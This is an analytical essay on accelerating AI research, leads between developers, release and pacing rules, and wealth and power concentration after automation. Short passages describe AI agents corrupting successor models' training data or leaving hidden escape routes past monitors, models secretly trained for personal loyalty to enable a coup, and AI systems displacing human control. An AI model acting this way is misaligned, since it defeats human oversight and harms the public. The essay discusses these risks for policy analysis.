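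Estimates by the evaluator METR can be used to roughly convert a lead in months into a difference in capability between real models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the tasks AI can handle, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubles about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is *D* months, a lead of *m* months multiplies that length by 2 to the power *m*/*D*.

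| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | About 100 times |

The best public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take people up to 27 hours. At the current rate of progress, models from a developer six months behind would manage tasks of about 8.5 hours. If task length doubled twice as fast, a developer with the same six-month lag would have models that manage only 2.7-hour tasks.

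The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would make a six-month lead worth a factor of 2.9 to 3.6. The task lengths are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, which could change the doubling time.

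A model that handles tasks 3.2 times as long isn't necessarily 3.2 times as useful. A follower can often split a 27-hour job into four parts and have a person check each one. The difference matters more when a job can't be split, such as finding a subtle fault in a large system, because the follower's model may fail completely.

### How strong the loop is now

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone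 made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic may therefore be pulling ahead, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Epoch AI says the acceleration it has measured across the industry is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easy to train in both fields because computers can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

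Outsiders can't check most of the case for a strong feedback loop at Anthropic. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details might help its competitors move faster, so the redactions are also an attempt to slow the spread of that knowledge.

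EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures published by OpenAI on how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

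The tasks AI does worst limit how much it can speed up a whole project. If tasks the AI completes successfully took researchers no time, and tasks it failed took them as long as before, a success rate of 79% would make that type of work 4.8 times as fast. A rate of 25% would make it only 1.3 times as fast. A project that needs equal amounts of both types would be about 2.1 times as fast.

AI still seems much better at carrying out research than at inventing something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI models to find a new training technique that worked as well as a recent one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen the paper that introduced the recent technique, and Epoch AI gave them computing time worth thousands of dollars. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers'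 gain. The test covered only one technique, but METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into three steps to work out whether it will keep accelerating. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he concludes that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure about the second, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Extra labour has already sped up progress without chips becoming the limit, which counts against the view of economists who expected chips to limit progress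 from the start. Chips could still become the limit later, and he thinks the evidence leaves open whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

Automating AI research could give a company a large lead even if progress did not keep accelerating. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast in either case. A developer that fully automated its research six months before its rival would gain an extra 6 to 12 months of progress, measured at the pace before automation. The gap would stop growing once the rival automated its research too.

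How much of that lead others could copy depends on where progress comes from. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually assumed. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A rival could learn an algorithm from a single leak but would still need chips to test and use it, so the leader's advantage in chips would probably last longer than its advantage in algorithms.

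### Growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger

Davidson had already applied similar reasoning to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. Today a country can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers, but with AGI it could spend that income on more AI and robots, which would produce more income to buy still more. Growth could then become superexponential, although most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

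He illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *Y*(*t*) is its output after *t* years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with *k* = 0.05.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the total |
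|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |

If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 2. Here the ratio grows even though neither country does anything to harm the other. The smaller economy is always exactly ten years behind on the same path, just as the rival AI developer in the earlier example is always six months behind.

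In year 10 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it must stop applying before then. The size of the gap depends heavily on what stops the growth. If physical limits halted growth at an output of 4, for example, the ratio would peak at 3 in year 5, and the smaller economy would catch up by year 15. The leader would dominate permanently only if it used its years ahead to take something that others could not get later.

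### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula assumes that each country grows entirely by its own efforts. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading group matters most. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or group of countries therefore must produce more than half of world output before it can pull away.

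Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level if it led in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, so the comparison works only if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's. The ratio would then go from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of 73%. But Britain's rise took generations, and the United States and Germany later overtook it in manufacturing. A group of countries wouldn't need such a rise, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

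No country makes everything it needs, however, and advanced chips depend on equipment and skills from many countries. If the leader cut off trade, it would have to rebuild whole industries. Davidson imagines that output everywhere would then fall to a third of its previous level. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and if its economy could double in a year or less, it would soon recover what it had lost. The leader might not have to cut off trade at all. Since it could survive without trade, it could demand terms that kept it ahead, or reduce its dependence gradually.

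That example depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's to a half, its share would drop from 60% to 50%, and it could no longer pull away. A leader that was strong in AI software but relied on foreign factories might well lose a larger share of its output than the countries that owned those factories. The need for self-sufficiency is therefore a more serious obstacle than Davidson allows, especially for a country only just above half of world output.

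### Keeping others from copying

Davidson considers diffusion the strongest objection to his argument. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the countries ahead of them. If the smaller economy in the table matched the larger one's growth rate from year 5 onwards, the ratio of their sizes would stay at 3 instead of rising to 11.

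Followers can learn from the leader in AI in many ways. Davidson notes that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute to answer. That alone made similar systems much easier to build. Other companies can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can rent, and engineers can buy a chip or a robot and take it apart. To stop all this, a government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales abroad, making the country poorer in the short run in order to gain a larger share of the world economy later.

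The leader would also need other countries' physical resources, because even very capable AI needs factories, raw materials and, at first, human workers, most of which are outside any one country. Davidson imagines American AI showing German workers how to make advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany, so the new technology would be spread around the world from the start. If several American companies competed to sell this help, the Germans might keep most of the profit. But a single American seller could charge far more, and could instruct its AI not to help customers copy the technology.

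One reply is that secrets will leak less once AI systems replace human researchers. Much of a company's knowledge now gets out when staff change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. AI systems would not resign to join a rival. Their owner could limit the information each copy had and record everything it did, and only a handful of people would need to understand the best methods.

This reply is convincing for leaks through staff, but full automation would make theft far more rewarding. Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only what one physicist knew about the atomic bomb, whereas a spy who stole the weights of an automated researcher could copy the system that does all of the company's research, although the thief would still need enough chips to run it. Secrecy inside the company also can't stop customers from learning from a model it sells. A leader would be best protected by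 keeping its strongest models to itself, but it would then lose the income from selling them.

Davidson tentatively concludes that technology would spread widely by default, and that only a large, coordinated effort could prevent this. He thinks the most likely source of such an effort is a US-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar group. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try to stop the spread, using obedient AI to run the government and block trade. An elected American government would find it hard to justify cutting off other democracies, since this would make its own citizens poorer and conflict with values many of them hold.

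### Would the winners turn on each other?

An alliance that outgrew the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group.

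He thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, because no smaller group within it would have an equally good cause for excluding the others. A single country would be even less likely to split, since its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. Members might also use AI to make binding promises to one another, or accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. The argument about ideology fits the history of the United States and the Soviet Union, which became rivals within a few years of defeating Germany together. An alliance of democracies might last longer, though its members would still have to trust the largest one not to leave.

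### Claiming resources in space

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than all others combined. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. Other countries would see the danger and try to claim a share, but the first to arrive might have an advantage that the others could not overcome.

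Space could lock in a lead even if each country claimed resources there only in proportion to its output. Suppose one country has reached 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it reaches the limits of technology, the others catch up, as the smaller economy does by year 15 in the example with a limit of 4. But if the leader has already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the others will have only the remaining 10% even after their technology catches up. The leader would have to build industry in space on an enormous scale before its rivals caught up, and then defend its claims.

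### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. The first company to automate its research could attract most of the investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals.

The company would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival matched its AI. He estimates that everyone else owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, far too much for the company to buy. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines, with nine months left before its monopoly ends. If the machines doubled in number every month, they would be worth $512 trillion when the monopoly ended. He originally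 estimated that, just after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion.

He has since become less sceptical, because AI might improve very rapidly before the company began building, and then design much faster machines. It is also easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help its competitors. But a company has no army, and a government would have strong national security reasons to step in long before the company owned half the world's industry. The company could succeed only if the government was too dependent on it to intervene, intervened too slowly, or was on its side.

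### The gap between internal and public models

The public can't easily see how large a developer's lead is, because the strongest models are internal. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. The data show a lasting acceleration only when the internal models are included. Someone who judged the company by its products would therefore underestimate how fast it was progressing.

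In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. He argues that as progress speeds up, a delay of the same length will leave public models further behind. He also expects delays to get longer, because a company racing to improve its AI would rather spend its effort on research than on preparing a release. Before a release, it has to build safeguards, prepare its cloud partners and deal with legal questions. It also has to train the model for tasks customers want, such as designing slides, that don't help it build the next model.

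Releases could also become politically risky. Patel thinks AI may be able to take over some office jobs completely within a year or two. If every new model threatened another group of workers, companies might fear that further releases would provoke the government, while secret research would draw no reaction. And if reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first would bring in much more money than selling today's models, a company would lose little by keeping its best model to itself.

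Competition discourages this for now, because developers need enormous revenue to pay for chips, and a company that holds back its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. But a developer well ahead of its rivals could release something much weaker than its internal model and still have the best product on the market. Patel's prediction is therefore most plausible when one developer is far ahead, which is also when keeping its best model private would be most dangerous.

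### Waiting periods and release-first rules

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes five principles for legislation, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop a more capable one, possibly 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. Amodei opposes halting AI development completely, because he believes AI can be developed safely and fears that a halt would let authoritarian states get ahead.

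Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. It is also delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Patel supports a waiting period but would require the model to be public throughout, so no model could help build its successor until it had been in public use for at least 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. The last column of the table shows the total of each wait over six generations.

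| Proposal | Wait for each model | Public access during the wait | Total over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | Not required | 12 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Not required | 12 to 18 months |
| Patel's rule | At least 90 days | Required | At least 18 months |

These totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Häggström seems right that 14 days would change little. A longer wait would matter most if the loop became very fast. A 90-day wait would barely affect a company that released a new generation every year, but it would more than double the 1.8-month interval in the earlier example.

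Patel's rule would slow the leader and let outsiders use its technology, whereas a waiting period that applied equally to all developers would only slow the leader. Ordinary users would get the model before it had helped to build a better one, and rivals could study it. Patel would still let companies make their public models refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use them to improve their own AI. In his example, Anthropic could do internal research with Claude Mythos only while the public had access to Claude Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards. The rule would therefore narrow the gap between the leader and outsiders in most abilities, but not in AI research, the ability that matters most for building the next model.

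#### Models that seem too dangerous to release

Some people think the companies' best internal models are already too dangerous to release to the public, or will be within months. Among millions of users, one determined person might eventually trick a model into helping with a biological weapon. Under Patel's rule, a company that withheld a model for fear of this could not use it for research on its successor either.

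Patel accepts that consequence. If a company can't trust its safeguards and monitoring when ordinary users have the model, he argues, it certainly shouldn't trust them when the model is building the next AI, which is more dangerous. Monitors that fail to notice a model helping a terrorist might also miss agents that corrupt the training data of future models or leave hidden ways for them to escape. He thinks that before a company lets a model build its successor, it must solve all the problems it would have to solve for a public release, and others too.

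His reply is strong against a company that doubts it can control its own model, but weaker when the danger comes from users. A perfectly obedient model would be very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist but might be safe with a few trusted researchers, so a company doesn't need to solve every problem of public release before using a model internally. But an obedient model that only one company may use poses a different danger, because it would give that company's leaders abilities that nobody else had. Patel proposes his rule partly to prevent such a concentration of power.

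Under a compromise, outside inspectors and a varied group of institutions could use a model that was too dangerous for general release. That would reduce the company's exclusive advantage, but it would also revive the Project Glasswing dispute over who chooses the recipients.

#### Rivals abroad and enforcement

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only about three to four months behind the best public American ones. A 90-day wait could use up most of that lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United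 States is serious.

Governments would also have trouble checking whether a company was secretly using a new model in its research. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. These figures would show whether AI was doing more to improve AI, but the public would still have to rely on the evaluators to confirm them.

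OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested tying limits to pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go beyond a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this measure doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much better at AI research without reaching the limit.

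## Ownership and political control once machines can do all work

Forcing AI companies to release their best models would narrow the gap in access but not change who owns the companies, data centres and robots. Ownership matters less while people can earn wages, because a worker with no savings can use cheap AI to do her job better. If machines could do all work, nearly all income would come from owning assets. Even if companies offered everyone the same AI agents at the same price, someone with $10 million in shares and a 5% return could spend $500,000 a year on them, while someone with no shares and no wage could buy none.

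Equal access would therefore not be enough. Taxes or public ownership could still limit the gap in wealth, as long as voters controlled the government. But a government that got its money from machines would have less reason to listen to voters.

### Why more capital used to raise wages

Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as machines, buildings and software. It is a complement to labour if the two must be used together, and a substitute if it can replace labour. Hammers and hands are complements, so as people make more hammers, each extra hammer becomes less useful and each pair of hands becomes more valuable.

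In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth naturally concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that this will probably be true in the future, although it wasn't in the past. They say that saving by the rich used to limit its own effect on inequality, since more capital lowered the return on capital and raised wages.

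Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when labour becomes relatively more expensive. In the standard formula, multiplying capital per worker by *m* multiplies the ratio of capital income to wages by *m* to the power (σ − 1)/σ. The table starts from an economy in which capital gets 40% of income and labour 60%.

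| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 40% |
| Doubled | 25% | 49% |
| Ten times as much | 6% | 68% |
| 100 times as much | 0.7% | 87% |

If σ is 0.5 and output starts at 100, doubling capital raises output to 125. Wages rise from 60 to 94, and capital income falls from 40 to 31. If σ is 2, the same doubling raises wages to 70 and capital income to 66.

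Most evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They add that growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries, whereas it would have kept accelerating if capital easily replaced labour, because capital could then have multiplied without a matching increase in workers.

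### What full automation would change

Robots that can build, run and repair other robots don't need human workers. Trammell and Patel argue that capital would then stay useful no matter how much of it people accumulated, so its share of income would approach 100%. Wages might still be high in absolute terms, but they would be a tiny part of total income.

If machines did all work, income would be about as unequal as ownership, which is far more unequal than wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

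The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house contributes nothing to making chips or robots, and much of its value comes from being near other people's jobs. Trammell and Patel therefore expect such houses to gain much less value from automation than shares in an AI company.

After that, fortunes would grow at different rates. Suppose two families each start with $1 million. One earns 8% a year and saves 90% of it, so its wealth grows by 7.2% a year. The other earns 5% and saves half, so its wealth grows by 2.5%. After 50 years they have about $32 million and $3.4 million, a ratio of more than nine to one. If the first family also earned 5%, so that only their saving differed, the ratio would be 2.6. If it earned 8% but also saved half, the ratio would be 2.1. The two advantages reinforce each other because saved money grows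 faster at a higher return.

The second family is still more than three times as rich as it was. But if it spends its capital, it can't earn it back through work. Trammell and Patel expect the largest fortunes to end up with those who start rich, save nearly everything, and take enough risk to grow quickly without going bankrupt. Wars, careless heirs and owners' deaths have often broken up such fortunes, but would do so less often in a more stable world where people live longer.

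#### Private companies

Large investors can earn more partly by buying into young companies before the public can. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would also have little reason to go public to raise money from everyone else.

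Trammell was less worried about this in June 2026, in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He noted that well over 80% of the value of sizeable American companies was still publicly traded, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. If he is right, ordinary investors could earn nearly the same returns as the rich, though the wealth gap would still grow if the rich saved more.

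#### Poor countries

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. If production no longer needed workers, poor countries could no longer catch up this way. Trammell and Patel expect each country's relative income to stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

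Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described a better outcome in the same discussion. If open-weight models stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones, AI could, like electricity, benefit its users more than its suppliers. A country like Nigeria could then use AI cheaply and share in the profits by buying a broad index of the world's companies. Trammell also favours buying such an index soon, perhaps through a national investment fund. The advice is sound, but the countries that need it most have the least money to invest, so it is hardest for them to follow.

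### Would people still have paid work?

Capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that labour's share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital keeps growing without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each new machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33% forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

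Albrecht is right that the extreme result needs extreme assumptions, though the 33% figure probably overstates the obstacle. Much of a chip's loss in value comes from the arrival of better machines, which doesn't reduce how much computing the older chip can do. A capital share of 80% would also be a very large change. If output grew fivefold while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would rise by two-thirds and capital income tenfold.

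Some people think human work will keep its value because customers want humans to do it. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that 81% of American workers farmed in 1810 and about 1% do now, and that the jobs that replaced farm work paid far better. He expects people to keep wanting human art, conversation and company even if machines do everything else.

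Imas has some experimental evidence for this. When he offered people a single art print for real money, they would pay much more if a human had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human print but the same for the AI print. People seemed to be paying for a connection with the artist, which mass production weakened. He thinks the same preference could preserve jobs in which only one part needs a person, such as a doctor who explains a diagnosis after machines have done the rest.

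Trammell replies that new products keep appearing. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt became cheap, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Imas accepts that this could happen again. He stresses that nobody has good data on how much people would pay to keep humans involved in most kinds of work. In June 2026, he knew of hardly any measurable effect of AI on overall employment.

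Even a strong taste for human services would not guarantee workers a large share if the owners of capital saved most of their income. Owners who save 90% and spend half of the rest on human services pay only 5% of their income to workers. Trammell argues that people who never tire of acquiring more machines will save the most, so in the long run they will hold most of the wealth and their tastes will largely decide what the economy produces.

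### Would people still own the machines?

All of this assumes that humans still own the capital and control the AI, which Mowshowitz disputes in *Dos Capital* (2026). He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and eventually own nearly all of it. Without property rights, they would find it hard to trade, even though their work would make up most of the economy. He thinks that people, with slower minds and no useful work, would probably lose control completely, and that their legal claims would not prevent this.

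Thompson also doubts that such powerful AI would stay under human control and remain subject to today's property law. If it did, he expects people's understanding of property to change considerably once machines could supply everyone. He sees little harm in others owning the robots if every material want is met.

These objections make it unwise to predict which families will be rich in 2200, but ownership remains a problem in the decades before then, when AI could do most work while people still controlled it. Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a long, rich life while others owned galaxies. However, he takes seriously the fear that wealth becomes power, which material comfort would not prevent.

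### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. By reducing saving, the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would come mainly from accumulating capital.

Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying for a tax on investment returns. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 4% after tax. With a 50% tax on returns, an investment has to earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 4% and 8%. Workers who would have used those machines earn less, while savers still get their 4%. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, since people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

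His argument is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages shrink, because the tax revenue could then easily outweigh the loss. How much harm a tax does also depends on its purpose. If output were 50 times today's, a tax of 2% of output would raise as much as the whole world now produces, which is why Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. Stopping the gap between fortunes from growing would take a much larger tax. In the example of the two families, the government would have to take about 4.4% of the richer family's wealth every year, more than half its return.

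Owners can also move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5%, the second country has twice as much of her capital as the first after about eight years. At 100%, this takes less than a year. Large countries can respond with threats. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats might fail against a tax haven that had attracted enough robots to outgrow the countries threatening it.

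Other taxes avoid some of these problems but do less about ownership. Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but a land tax can't raise more than the land earns. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, doesn't discourage saving, but Trammell and Patel think that ownership would still concentrate under it. They consider large inheritances a promising target, because about half of what people leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. An inheritance tax would raise little, however, from owners who rarely died.

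### Public stakes and the windfall clause

A government could instead give people capital. Imas sees one advantage in this over a basic income (a regular payment to everyone). People who need the payment to buy food depend on whoever is in office to continue it, whereas shareholders have a legal right to their income. That right offers some protection, but a government that can cancel a payment may also be able to seize shares.

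Choosing which shares to buy is difficult because a fund that bet on today's leading AI company could lose everything if a robotics firm overtook it. Trammell suggests raising money through a broad tax and buying shares at market prices, rather than seizing whichever company is most famous. Buying a broad index would reduce the risk further.

To pay 340 million Americans $20,000 a year each, a fund earning 5% would need $136 trillion of capital, about a third of Davidson's $400 trillion estimate of the world's productive capital. A fund earning 20% would need $34 trillion. A fund would therefore be much more affordable if automation raised returns, although shares might by then cost more. Recipients could also sell their shares, and would then have no wages with which to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might become necessary to limit how fast people spend their capital.

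Trammell adds that if everyone owned shares, AI profits would reach everyone even if a few companies led the industry, and a comfortable lead would let those companies slow down for safety. But owning shares doesn't guarantee control. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta although other investors own most of it, so a public fund would need voting rights to affect how a company used its AI.

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company promises to donate part of its profits above a set share of world output, which doesn't require a new tax. At a threshold of 1%, the clause would apply only to a company with more than $1 trillion in annual profits, so automation could make the owners of capital very rich as a group without any company reaching the threshold. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually captured only a minor part of the gains. The promise would also have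 little effect if the company could move its profits to a new firm that had never signed it, or if the company became too powerful for any court to enforce the promise. Even if the company kept its promise, the donations would share income without transferring ownership.

The speed of automation affects whether governments act. Imas notes that a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency, and that governments spent heavily and quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A slow loss of good jobs might provoke a much weaker response. American telephone companies gradually replaced their operators with machines between 1920 and 1940, and many operators moved into worse-paid work.

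### How wealth could turn into rule

Rich people have always had influence, but they have needed many others to carry out large plans. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or tell the press. If AI did their jobs, a small group could carry out such plans without persuading any of them.

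In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that AI would make it much easier to turn money into labour. Very large human organisations are hard to coordinate, but a billionaire with enough computing power could run millions of copies of a capable AI worker. The billionaire could use them to earn more money, lobby every member of a legislature individually or shape what the public reads.

Governments would also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy, educated people would no longer pay most of the taxes. Hadshar compares a state funded by AI to one funded by oil, and estimates that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a strong democracy. One explanation is that Norway was already democratic when it found oil, which is encouraging for today's democracies. Another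 is that Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, in which case its example is much less encouraging for states that would get nearly all their revenue from AI.

She imagines that rich democracies still hold elections, in which candidates compete to offer the largest benefits and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, AI systems made by a few companies help the parties choose candidates, and a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what AI is used for. Redistribution would not prevent this, because people living comfortably on benefits would still have no work to withhold if the government ignored them.

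Power could also change hands suddenly. A president might have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law. The head of an AI company might secretly train its models to serve him and to pass that loyalty on to the models they help build. If governments and armies used those models, he could turn them against the state. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup because the rest of the army believed it had already lost, so a small automated force might be enough too.

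Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the end of human labour, because people can have power through what they can destroy as well as what they produce. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on their essay that the most destructive weapons available to ordinary people threaten other people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. Such weapons would also give the state a reason to watch or shrink its population. Kulveit's reply is persuasive, and a political system that relied on citizens threatening mass murder would be terrible even if it worked. Elections, courts and divided control of the army are much better protection, but people would have to secure them before losing their economic leverage.

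### Could such rule last?

Karnofsky admitted in *Weak point in most important century: lock-in* that his earlier case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant institution with human-level AI could keep its goals unchanged for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It would have to preserve a record of its goals, keep its AI systems loyal to those goals, and stop outsiders from interfering.

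Preserving the record is the easiest part, because computers can correct random errors by keeping several copies and using the version most of them share. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of an error at a given point in the record, the chance that at least two are wrong there is 0.03%, and more copies reduce it further.

Keeping the AI systems loyal is less certain. They would have to learn about a changing world, and learning could shift their goals. The institution could check them against the original and have systems with slightly different experience vote. But voting helps only if the systems make different mistakes, and copies of the same system may share a flaw that nobody noticed at the start. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

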